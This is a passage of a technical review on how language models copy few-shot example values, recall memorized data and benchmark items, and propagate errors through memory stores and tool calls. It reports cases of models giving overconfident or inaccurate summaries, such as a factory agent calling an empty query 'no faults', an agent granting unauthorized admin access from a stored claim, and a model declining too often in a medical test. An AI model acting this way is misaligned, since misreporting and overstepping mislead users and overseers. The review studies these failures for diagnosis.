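Pruning can help only if the model is able to produce the right answer once the copied one is out of the way. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up words. Their prompts gave an ending for each of four properties and showed three of the four possible combinations:

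| Property or combination | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|
| small | dap-il |
| big | trum-or |
| one | fen-um |
| many | pab-nak |
| small, one | gib-il-um |
| small, many | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug-? |

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that imitates the closest example, "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". This is a partial copy, so it wouldn't count under Ali and colleagues' definition. Yang and colleagues measured each model's preference as

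P(copy) = P(copied answer) / (P(copied answer) + P(correct answer))

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. Size alone did not decide it, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. Within most families, however, the larger models copied less:

| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
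|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410 million) | 0.80 (12 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5 billion) | 0.02 (7 billion) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1 billion) | 0.16 (13 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6 billion) | 0.00 (8 billion) |

A model can learn all the parts of a task long before it can combine them, as versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training show. After about 340 billion tokens, the model could give the right ending for each property and reproduce combinations that the prompt had shown. It needed about 1.5 trillion tokens to pick the missing combination from four options more often than chance, and about 3.6 trillion to write the correct word unaided in 15% of cases.

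Yang and colleagues also tried to suppress copying directly. While training a small model further, they took ten attention heads that favored the copied answer and penalized them for attending to the closest example's ending. The heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct word. Giving a model practice did work. When short documents that defined endings and then used them made up 3% of the further training text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens, and the model soon wrote the correct word almost every time. But the skill was narrow, and similar training of larger models brought no consistent gain on other tasks that involve combining rules.

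These results fit the gains from pruning, because Ali and colleagues mostly used tasks that their models could already do some of the time. Models seem to copy partly because they can't produce a better answer. In the invoice case, the better answer is null, and a model needs to have learned to give it when a field has no value.

### Similarity between the example and the input

The closest example had much more influence than the others in Yang and colleagues' test. When they deleted it from the prompt, Pythia-2.8B's odds of giving the correct answer rather than the copied one rose about 27-fold, making the correct answer the more likely of the two. Deleting unrelated lines made almost no difference.

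Researchers had seen a similar effect in much older models. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, whether each product review was positive or negative, and included that review among the examples. GPT-J repeated the example's label 91% of the time when the label was correct and 74% of the time when it was wrong. The 74% is stronger evidence of copying, because GPT-J got only about 16% of these reviews wrong when it had ordinary, correctly labeled examples.

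Random labels also lowered accuracy when the examples were similar to the review but not identical. With 16 unrelated sentences and random labels as examples, GPT-J classified 78% of the reviews correctly. With the 16 most similar sentences the researchers could find, again with random labels, its accuracy dropped to 62%, worse than the 73% it achieved with no examples. The finding by Min and colleagues that random labels do little harm therefore applies only when the examples are not much like the input.

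### Repeated answers, order and number of examples

Early work on few-shot prompting found that models favor labels that appear often in the examples, appear last, or were common in training, as Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) recount in *BiasICL*. They tested the effect of frequency by asking three leading commercial models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) whether skin lesions in photographs were malignant. As the researchers raised the share of malignant cases among the examples, all three models called more of the new lesions malignant. GPT-4o and Gemini showed the same effect when checking chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, but Claude declined to answer too often to give usable results. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, found that frequent labels had less influence on larger and instruction-tuned models when they judged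 the sentiment of film reviews.

Balancing the labels does not always solve the problem. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two write from left to right, and three are diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes. The models sorted sentences into two classes, and the researchers tried 20 pairs of labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "circle" and "square." They looked for "label collapse," in which a model gives the same label at least 80% of the time and is right only about as often as chance.

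With eight examples in alternating order, Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs that gave usable results, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. All five models answered "circle" for nearly every sentence, however the examples were arranged, but they all handled "strong" and "weak" well. A model that always answers "circle" scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as one that guesses, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the collapse.

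The examples often did not cause the wrong labels in these tests, even though every wrong label counted as a copy under Ali and colleagues' definition because both labels appeared in the examples. In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model already favored the same word when the prompt contained no examples. In a separate analysis, Guo and Yuan subtracted each model's average preference for one label over the other across all the test sentences. This restored accuracy in 36 of 45 collapsed cases, so the models had usually detected the difference between the sentences, but a fixed preference for one word had outweighed it.

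When ten or more examples alternated between "true" and "false", starting with "true", Llama-3 answered "true" 28–44% of the time if the number of examples was odd and 79–91% if it was even. This is the reverse of the pattern expected from the older findings, because an odd number makes "true" both the more frequent label and the last one. Putting the correct or most common case last is therefore not a reliable way to steer a model.

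Adding more examples can either reduce copying or encourage it. Ali and colleagues tested up to 64 examples and found that pruning Bloom-560M helped less as the number grew, which suggests that the model copied less once the task was clearer. But more examples also make accidental patterns easier to learn. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) chose examples so that one class had short texts and the other long ones. From about eight examples on, models generally began to use length as a clue, and the effect usually grew with more examples. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to cause this. By the same logic, ten sample invoices that all happen to be in US dollars could mislead a model more than one would.

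### Training models to use examples

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a particular task, and include examples in the training prompts so that it learns to use them. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of these examples affects how much the model later copies. They trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. Each training prompt contained up to five sentences with their translations, which the researchers chose in one of three ways:

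| Examples in the training prompts | Result with closely related examples | Result with unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Gained little from them | Translated well |
| The most similar sentences available | Translated well | Translated less well and copied more |
| A contrasting mixture | Among the best | Close to the best |

In the contrasting mixture, half of the prompts had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. In about a tenth of the prompts with only random or only similar examples, the researchers also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the sentence to translate and its correct translation.

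They used three probes to follow what the models were learning:

- The in-weights probe compares a model's translation when the prompt has random examples with its translation when there are none. If the two are alike, the model is relying on what it learned in training.
- The in-context probe adds a paraphrase of the sentence, with the correct translation, to a set of random examples. The score is high if the output resembles the translations of the examples that are most like the sentence.
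- The blind-copy probe uses the same examples but shuffles the translations so that none belongs to its sentence. A model that goes by similarity should return the wrong translation that now accompanies the paraphrase. The copy score measures how closely the output matches any of the other translations.

Training with random examples made the in-context score fall steadily, as the models learned to ignore their prompts. Similar examples gave the lowest in-weights scores and the highest copy scores. A model that always has a near match in its prompt has less need to learn the task and gets little practice at telling useful examples from useless ones. With the contrasting mixture, models kept both in-context and in-weights abilities and copied less.

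Malu and colleagues call the third probe a stress test, because no real prompt would contain shuffled translations. Another weakness is that the correct translation is still in the prompt, next to the wrong sentence, so a model that translates well can earn a high copy score without copying. Good translation is unlikely to explain the main result, however, since the models with the highest copy scores were generally the worst at translating without related examples.

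Blind copying also occurred in ordinary prompts. A Qwen model trained on similar examples had to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian. It returned, word for word, the translation of an example that read "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose." A reader who knew no Lithuanian might not notice the error, since the output was a plausible sentence from a medicine leaflet. A Llama model made the same mistake with a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report, returning the Tamil translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences shared little except the word "Iraq". Models trained on the contrasting mixture attempted a real translation in both cases. Both errors are clear instances of example leakage, but the researchers picked them as illustrations and don't report how often such errors happened.

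### When copying is a sound inference

It may be wrong to call all of this a bias. Two nearly identical product reviews probably deserve the same label, so a model that follows the closest example will usually be right. Similar examples also generally improve results. *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that choosing the five examples most similar to the input, by its own measure of similarity, helped even Qwen3-32B. The frequency of labels can be informative too. If a quarter of a clinic's lesions are malignant and the examples reflect that, a model should take it into account, and Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the label frequencies in the examples to those in the real data. Ali and colleagues' definition counts only errors, so it doesn't measure how often the same behavior led to a correct answer.

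Copying is unsound when a model follows an example even though the question asks for something else. Yang and colleagues tested what a model's answer depends on by preventing the model from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. When they hid the word "many" in the question from Qwen3-8B, it switched from the correct answer to the copied one, so its original answer had depended on what the question asked for. When they hid the closest example's ending from Pythia-2.8B, it switched from the copied answer to the correct one, so its original answer had depended on the example instead of the question. Malu and colleagues' shuffled translations similarly distinguish between models that copy from the most relevant example and models that copy from any of them.

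Lyu and colleagues' test with identical reviews is harder to interpret. GPT-J repeated labels that were wrong by ordinary standards, but a user who labels a glowing review "terrible" may be using a private labeling scheme and want the model to follow it. Whether the copied label is an error depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the output.

In record extraction, how useful an example is as a guide to the right answer depends on the field. Two invoices from the same supplier probably share a currency and a layout, so an example can be a reasonable guide to those. It is a poor guide to the total or the due date, and no guide to the invoice number, which has to be different. Such invoices can be almost identical except in these fields. None of these studies tested whether the effect of similarity carries over from classification to extraction. If it does, a model would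 be most likely to copy these fields when the sample invoice closely resembles the real one, even though they are the fields where copying is least justified.

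## Values that come from training memory, not from the prompt

A model can also return sample data that wasn't in its prompt. Some text recurs so often in training that the model learns to reproduce it, such as the name "John Doe", dummy passwords from coding tutorials and the opening rows of practice datasets. These values aren't example leakage, but they can look the same in a finished record.

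### How an empty field calls up a stock value

If thousands of web pages in the training data follow "email:" with "user@example.com", the model learns to give that address a high probability after similar text. A field name and a familiar layout can then be enough to make the model output it. As with copied values, the risk is greatest when the real document has no value for the field.

Models can repeat the same stock values very often. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at the security company had various models write 20,656 web applications, each time asking for one ready for production. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Many of the applications had a built-in login such as user@example.com with the password "password123". The most common values differed by model, and GPT-5's most common secret was "supersecretjwt".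 An application uses such a secret to sign the tokens that prove who has logged in, so anyone who guesses the secret can forge a token. The researcher did this in a restaurant ordering application and gained administrator access.

Invicti attributes the repeated secrets to examples in the code the models were trained on, but the researcher didn't trace them to any training data. The prompts are an unlikely source because they varied widely in theme and technology. Invention is harder to rule out, since a model that needed a string that looked like a secret might also make up "supersecretkey". Longer and less predictable text is better evidence of memory.

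### Practice datasets

Nobody can guess a whole table of measurements, so a model that reproduces one must have seen it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this for several well-known datasets, as Bordt, Nori and colleagues found in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024). They used four tests:

- The header test shows the model the first rows of a file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random position in the file.
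- The feature completion test hides one unusual value in a row, such as a passenger's name, and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

Both models passed the header test on all six datasets that had been public before 2021. They also appeared to have memorized later rows from four of these, including the Titanic passenger list and the Iris flower measurements. On Adult, a set of census records, they knew only the opening rows, which often appear in notebooks, the documents in which programmers publish code together with its output. The models showed no sign of having memorized five datasets that were newer or harder to obtain.

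Recent models still do this. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) found that Gemini 3.6 Flash could recite rows 2 to 25 of the Adult dataset. When the model had to write new rows from the column names alone, about 70% of them were verbatim copies of the file's first 25 rows. The task was much like filling in an empty field, since the model had names but no data. Classifiers trained on the copies performed nearly as well as those trained on synthetic rows from the method Nnona was testing, so the copying could go unnoticed.

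That method gives the model statistics about the real data to match, and none of the 25 rows appeared in its output. The statistics may not be the only reason, because a later step selects rows and redraws some of their values, which could also break up a copied row.

Meaningful field names seem to be an important cue. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites research that found effects of memorized data in datasets with informative column names or readable categories. By this logic, an agent is more likely to recall a memorized value for a field called "due_date" than for one called "field_4".

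Repetition in training also affects memorization. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) trained a model built specifically for tables many times on the same samples and found moderate signs of memorization in 8 of 10 tasks. The signs largely vanished under realistic training conditions. A recalled date is therefore more likely to come from a template invoice that many websites reproduce than from an invoice that appeared online once.

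A model may have learned from a dataset without being able to recite it. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly and Llama-8B completed only 5, although Iris is one of the most widely reproduced datasets. Memory can also shape the values a model makes up. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the name and column names of a California housing dataset, along with examples from other datasets. It produced new rows that matched the real data's overall statistics but were not copies. A search for the exact values would find no source for these rows, even though they depend on what the model saw in training.

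### How examples in the prompt trigger recall

Examples in a prompt can lead a model to output text it memorized in training, even when the examples don't contain that text. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) took 200 items from each of four datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen in training. They gave GPT-4 the first 60–80% of each item and asked for the rest. The prompt also contained 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset, each split in two the same way.

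They sorted the completions into three categories. An exact match was identical to the original ending, a near-exact match overlapped with it considerably and had a similar meaning and structure, and an inexact match was different. Exact and near-exact matches counted as memorization. GPT-4 did the initial sorting, and human reviewers changed 5% of its decisions.

Without examples, GPT-4 reproduced 11–16.5% of the endings, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 examples the range was 18–63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it was 24–75%. For two of the datasets, recall rose little after the first 25 examples, leveling off at around 40% and 53%. Naming the dataset in the instructions made a difference only when there were no examples, which suggests that the examples were enough to identify it. Removing the examples' labels had little effect on recall for three of the four datasets.

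These figures probably overstate how much GPT-4 had memorized, because some endings are easy to guess. The highest rate was for WNLI, a dataset in which the second sentence often restates part of the first. After "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", GPT-4 had to produce "Pete is very successful". Examples also show a model how long an ending should be. With 25 examples, GPT-4 completed an entry about a moth with the name of its family and a sentence about Spain. With 50, it stopped after the family name, which made the match exact. Golchin and colleagues did not include a dataset that GPT-4 had never seen, which would have shown how many matches came from guessing.

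*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* sets a much stricter standard. It tested four base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a test question, and the researchers let the model keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's complete question, all the options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but excluded paraphrases and items already in the prompt. For most programming tasks, the code had to match the reference solution, not just work.

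The table shows the share of each test that leaked:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
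| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of memory. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other. The HumanEval results are more convincing because ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a problem description with its original misspelling, "examble", which a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

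All the prompts contained examples, so the study can't show how much the examples contributed. The test question may have been the stronger cue, because the recited items often followed it in their original order. The rates also don't apply to deployed systems, which normally stop a model once it has answered.

Still, both studies suggest a risk in using published sample data in a prompt. If the Acme record were the first row of a well-known tutorial file, it might lead the model to fill in Harbour Paper's due date from the file's second row, which is not in the prompt. Neither study tested record extraction, so how often this happens is unknown.

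A model may also treat recalled text as part of its instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on programming and technical tasks graded by hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3, the model stated rules from the hidden tests that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything its tools had returned. One task was to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task didn't mention any. Asking a model where it found a due date is therefore not a reliable way to trace the date.

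### Removing the cues

Researchers can test whether a model is answering from memory by changing details that might trigger recall. When Bordt and colleagues altered a few digits and disguised names and other identifiers in the Titanic data, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting who survived fell from 96% to 82%. Similar changes had no significant effect on datasets it had not memorized. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes another test, in which the prompt omits every example of one class and the model must label items from that class. A model that relied only on the prompt would never give the missing label, so any correct answers must come from prior knowledge.

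Entity masking replaces names, places and dates with neutral placeholders. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) used it to test whether models judge news claims by recalling how events turned out. They asked three models to label 2,554 claims true or false without evidence, first with the original wording and then with placeholders. They also measured each model's confidence, the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False".

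| Model | True claims it called true, original → masked | Change in confidence on true claims | Change in confidence on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42.1% → 13.1% | −27.9 points | −8.9 points |
| phi-4 | 27.7% → 3.9% | −25.0 points | −7.5 points |
| GPT-2-XL | 39.4% → 68.6% | +8.7 points | +9.6 points |

Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because with placeholders it labeled nearly every claim false, and about two-thirds of the claims were false.

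GPT-2-XL was the control. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it had almost no outcomes to recall. Placeholders still changed its answers substantially, and in the opposite direction. A change after masking therefore doesn't prove that a model relied on memory, since placeholders can shift predictions for other reasons.

Placeholders might simply push a model toward one answer, so Lu and Setiawan compared true claims with false ones. A general push should shift both by about the same amount, as happened in GPT-2-XL. In the two newer models, confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, which is consistent with the models no longer being able to draw on remembered outcomes.

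The control is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is also a much weaker model. The masking software labeled COVID-19 as a person, so one claim became a report of a new vaccine to fight "PERSON_1". A more capable model might reject that as nonsense without any memory of the original. A better control would be a model of similar ability trained only on older text. The results are good evidence that memory plays a part, but they don't establish exactly how large a part.

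### Tracing the invoice date

In the invoice example, 2025-01-31 came from the Acme record and 2018-06-30 from a template that the model had seen in training. A developer who found a wrong date could run three checks to tell these origins apart:

| Check | Copied from the Acme record | Recalled without help from the record | Recalled because the record was a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the whole prompt for the date | Present | Absent | Absent |
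| Change only the sample date | Output follows the change | Output stays the same | Output probably stays the same |
| Delete the Acme record | Date usually disappears | Date remains | Date usually disappears |

The search has to cover tool descriptions and standing instructions as well as the visible example. The developer should also run each version several times, because a model's output can vary between runs of the same prompt. Deleting the record isn't enough to show where the date came from, since the date would disappear whether the model had copied it from the record or the record had led the model to recall it from training.

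A date that isn't in the prompt may be invented rather than recalled. If the model calculated it as 30 days after the issue date, it should change when the issue date on the invoice is changed, while a recalled date should stay the same. The best evidence of memory is a public template that contains both the date and other details from the output, such as an unusual reference number. A match on the date alone is weak evidence because the model could have guessed it.

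The developer could also use masking here, replacing the template's distinctive wording with neutral terms to see whether 2018-06-30 disappears. To control for the effect of the neutral terms, the developer should make the same replacements in an invoice with a newly written layout that the model can't have seen.

The fix depends on where the date came from. If the model copied it from the sample record, the developer can remove it from the record or replace it with an obvious placeholder. If it came from the model's training, editing the sample date probably won't help, and the developer usually can't change the model's weights. Renaming the field or replacing a published sample with an original one may remove the cue that triggers the memorized date. In both cases, the developer also needs to let the model leave the field empty, and checking the output against the invoice would reject either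 date.

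## Example values in extracted records and tool calls

Other programs often act on a model's output before a person reads it. An extraction system saves the output as a record, and an agent uses it to run a search or a database query. A value copied from an example in the prompt can pass through several of these steps before anyone notices its effects, and by then they are no longer looking at the prompt.

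### From the prompt to the stored record

An extraction system typically has a fixed prompt template and inserts each new document into it. The sample due date from the Acme record could reach a company's accounts as follows:

1. A developer puts the Acme record in the template, so the model receives it with every invoice.
2. The program inserts the text of the Harbour Paper invoice, which gives no due date.
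3. The model generates a record with 2025-01-31 as the due date.
4. The program checks the format, finds no errors and saves the record under Harbour Paper's name, without the prompt.
5. Later, an employee asks an assistant when the invoice is due. The assistant retrieves the record and answers "31 January".

After the fourth step, nothing in the database connects the date with Acme. The same template accompanies every other invoice, so other records without a due date could get the same date.

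The layout of a few-shot template may make copying easier. *Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of extraction from documents with complex layouts, gives a typical template. It puts the example document, the task and the finished extraction between labeled tags, then uses the same tags for the real document. The prompt ends with the tag that opens an extraction, and the sample values followed that tag the last time it appeared. Induction heads respond to this kind of repeated context.

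The financial assistant in the forum thread *Few-shot examples "leaking" into responses in Q&A system* failed at the third step. Its developer had told GPT-3.5 to use only the last dataset in the prompt and to return "answer not found" if the data wasn't there. The model still occasionally answered with facts from the examples. The developer gave no error rate and did not post the prompt, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but the case shows that a rule for missing data doesn't always prevent leakage. The documentation for LangExtract, Google's extraction library, warns of the same problem.

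Someone in the thread suggested that this happens because developers often write few-shot examples as earlier turns of a chat, which a chat model normally treats as real and still relevant. Another developer had used math problems as examples and found that they sometimes turned up in later conversation.

### Why fields go missing

A field can be missing from the model's input even when the original document contains it. Software that reads scanned pages may skip a line, or a program may split a long document and send the model only the part without the date. The examples can also leave too little room in the prompt for the whole document. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from scanned forms, tested 20 sets of three examples. With one set, the prompt for a Qwen model cut off part of the real form in all 47 tests, presumably because the examples took up too much space.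 The benchmark's averages exclude that set, but a working system that used it would have sent the model all three examples and only part of the form.

Extra examples did not reliably improve the results. Working from scanned text, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest with three examples, but on one measure it did worse with two than with one or none. Each example adds another set of values that the model could copy, so a developer should test whether it improves the results.

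### Sample people in memory and knowledge-graph prompts

Some assistants keep facts about users from one conversation to the next. A model extracts the facts from each conversation, and a program stores them and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Other systems build a knowledge graph, which stores people, organizations and places as points and the relationships between them as links. A model reads documents one passage at a time and lists the people, organizations, places and relationships it finds.

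The prompts for both kinds of system often contain sample people and specific facts about them. *Smart Extraction*, a guide from MemoryPlugin, a company that sells a memory product, quotes the prompt of mem0, an open-source memory system. Microsoft has published the default prompt of GraphRAG, its knowledge-graph system. Similar samples appear in LangChain's *entity extraction*, part of a library for building agents, and on the web page *LLM Prompts used in GraphRAG*.

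| Prompt | Sample content | How easily a reader could spot a copy |
|---|---|---|
| mem0 | John is a software engineer. | With difficulty, since it is true of many real users |
| GraphRAG | Samuel Namara was a prisoner at Alhamia Prison in Tiruzia. | Easily, since the places don't exist |
| LangChain | Alice Palace has been CEO of MongoDB since January 1, 2018. | With difficulty in business documents, since MongoDB is a real company |
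| *LLM Prompts used in GraphRAG* | John Doe, ACME Corp, New York, Annual Conference 2024 | Easily for ACME Corp, but not for New York |

Even an obvious placeholder may be hard to trace. LangChain's *ENTITY EXTRACTION INSTRUCTIONS* use the name "John Doe" to explain how to combine several names for one person. If "John Doe" turned up in a finished graph, the model could have copied it from those instructions or recalled it from training.

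GraphRAG's default prompt contains 15 sample entities and 12 sample relationships, all of which Microsoft's team invented. The model must give each relationship it extracts a numeric strength, but the prompt provides no scale, so the model has to infer one from the samples. Nine of the 12 sample relationships have a strength of 2. A user would probably notice the sample entity Samuel Namara in a graph about chemistry, but not a strength of 2 copied from the same sample.

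Microsoft also offers a tool that writes new examples from the user's own documents. For a technology podcast, the examples included real passages in which Bill Gates and other guests spoke. On a test passage, the model found nine entities and eight relationships with the new prompt, compared with seven and six with the default prompt. However, an entity copied from these examples would be a real person who appears elsewhere in the collection. A search of the whole collection would find the name and miss the error, so a check has to search only the passage the model was reading.

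Some prompts also push the model to extract more. GraphRAG prompts the model over several turns to extract anything it missed. According to MemoryPlugin, mem0's newer prompt instructs the model to extract a fact when in doubt, to expect 5 to 15 memories from a conversation of ten or more messages, and to reread the conversation if it has fewer than three. These instructions address a real fault, in which models record the first topic in detail and ignore the rest. But if a long conversation contains nothing worth storing, the expected number works much like a required field for which the input has no value. The quoted mem0 prompt partly guards against this with a sample in which the message "Hi." produces an empty list.

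### The search for leaked sample people

There appears to be no documented case of a sample person from one of these prompts reaching a stored memory or graph. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few developers publish audits of their stored data and a bug report about a single odd name could easily go unnoticed. None of the seven entities in the output Microsoft published for its default prompt came from the samples, but that output was for one passage chosen for a demonstration.

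In *mem0-vigil-recall* (2026), the user jamebobob reports auditing a whole mem0 memory store and finding that 97.8% of the 10,134 entries saved over 32 days were junk. A small model, gemma2:2b, extracted the facts for the first 20 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for the last 12. The summary of the audit doesn't attribute any of the junk to examples in the prompt, so the audit shows only that a memory system can accumulate thousands of bad entries.

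*Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares a memory system that stores extracted facts with one that stores the conversation word for word. The examples in the extraction prompt paraphrased material from the benchmark's conversations, and one overlapped with a test question, so an example that leaked into the stored facts could have led to a correct answer. The researchers replaced the examples with fictional people in workplace and travel scenes and ran the extraction again. The word-for-word system's lead fell from 14.7 to 13.1 percentage points. Since that system doesn't use the extraction prompt, the result suggests that the overlapping examples had not inflated the other system's score. However, the comparison used overall scores, which a few stored example facts might not have changed.

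### How a stored error becomes evidence

Once a wrong value is in memory, an assistant can base later answers on it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed errors through the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. They took questions that the assistant had answered correctly and altered the records that held the answers, either removing the fact or replacing it with a plausible wrong value. The assistant then processed the rest of the conversation, which gave it chances to update its memory, and answered the question again. For comparison, they repeated each test with a harmless edit that only reordered the record's sentences.

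| | Fact removed | Fact replaced with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Assistant retrieved the altered record | 85% | 100% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the harmless edit | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the altered record | 62% | 97% |

A wrong value did more harm than a missing one, which is a practical reason to leave a field empty. A system that finds no due date may look elsewhere, but one that finds a wrong date has no obvious reason to. A wrong value raised the error rate by 10 percentage points when another record or image in memory contained the fact, but by 68 when none did, which may well be the case for a due date.

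When the researchers asked the assistant to check its own answers, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with a planted value, because the stored record supported the answer. The planted values did not come from prompt examples, and the tests used a single 30-billion-parameter model. But the stored Acme date would also support a wrong answer, because the assistant could quote it from a valid record.

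Memory systems also store material from the wrong part of a conversation. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) wrote dialogues in which the assistant mentioned false details about the user that the user never confirmed. On the shorter of two test sets, the five systems whose stored memories they could inspect saved between 19% and 55% of these details. Memobase saved the fewest, but it also saved only 15% of the facts it should have. GPT-4o scored these results, which date from 2025 and may not describe current versions of the systems. A sample person in a prompt poses a similar problem, since the system has to separate what the user said from other text in the same context.

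Extraction can also make a doubtful claim look certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes systems that turned a casual, hedged remark into a firm statement with a date. In its main example, an agent read a stored claim that a user named Alice was an administrator and gave her unauthorized access. The agent relied on the claim's confident wording rather than its source, and it could not check the claim because the original remark was no longer in its context. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points to the same risk in later tasks, which may draw new conclusions from several stored memories.

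*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports that restoring the corrupted memory was more effective at stopping an error from spreading than correcting only the affected conversation. Doing both removed nearly all of the remaining effect. An employee who tells the assistant the right date for the invoice should therefore also make sure that someone fixes the stored record.

### From a tool description to a confident summary

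To use a tool, an agent needs a description of what the tool does and which parameters, or inputs, it takes. The description lists each parameter's name, its type, such as text or a number, and whether it is required. In the tool call, the model gives a value, called an argument, for each parameter it uses.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a failure by an agent based on Qwen3-32B that had to report on faults at a factory's bonding station. The table compares that case with a made-up one in which the wrong argument comes from an example in the tool description.

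| Step | Factory agent | Hypothetical invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter in the tool description | Station identifier, as free text | Invoice number, as free text, "for example INV-1001" |
| User's request | Show fault trends for the bonding station | Has the Harbour Paper invoice been paid? |
| Value the model lacks | S4 | HP-7734 |
| Argument in the call | BOND-1 | INV-1001 |
| Result | No rows | Payment record for Acme Corp |
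| Summary | No faults; quality is excellent | Yes, it has been paid |

The bonding station actually had the highest fault rate on the production line that week. The database had no station called BOND-1, so the query returned nothing, and the agent took the empty result to mean there were no faults. The summary used correct technical terms and named a relevant industry standard, so only someone who read the query could have seen the problem.

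An agent could also copy an example value, such as INV-1001, from a tool description. If that is a real invoice number, the query will succeed but return data about the wrong company. A rule that flags empty results would catch BOND-1 but not INV-1001.

Empty results can mislead people as well as models. MemoryPlugin's *How Memory Systems Break in Production* reports that the company's conversation summaries failed completely for two weeks because a password-like key was missing from the server. Nobody noticed at first because a failed job looked the same as a job with nothing to summarize.

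### How often the factory agent invented identifiers

Chethan then measured the problem in simulated data for six industries, including aircraft parts, drugs and food. Each industry had 12 questions, one per tool, for a total of 72. The questions used ordinary phrases such as "the bonding station", so the model had to work out each identifier. It answered every question twice, once with free-text parameters and once with parameters that accepted only values from a list of real identifiers.

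With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. The rate ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in drugs and in food. With the list, it invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

Only 14 of the free-text queries returned correct results, and three of those used a value from a different industry's setup. Chethan gives two conflicting accounts of the rest. In the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned no data and the other four caused database errors. In a table, the 27 empty results came from valid queries and are counted separately from the 31 invented identifiers. Only the table's counts add up to the total of 72, so the share of invented identifiers that failed without an error is uncertain.

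None of the invented identifiers is known to have come from an example. Chethan describes no sample calls in the prompts, and names such as "CNC-BAY-A" and "TABLET-PRESS-1" fit the wording of the questions and common ways of naming machines. The study is therefore evidence that the model made up identifiers rather than copying them. Chethan did not test few-shot prompting with valid identifiers, which might have helped the model learn the naming scheme but would also have given it identifiers to copy.

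### What a list of permitted values can prevent

The list in Chethan's experiment ruled out identifiers that don't exist and described each valid one, for example by identifying S4 as the bonding station. Chethan didn't test these two functions separately but expects that a list without descriptions would remove most invented identifiers. A model would still need information about which station each code refers to, since the codes S1 to S6 don't indicate this.

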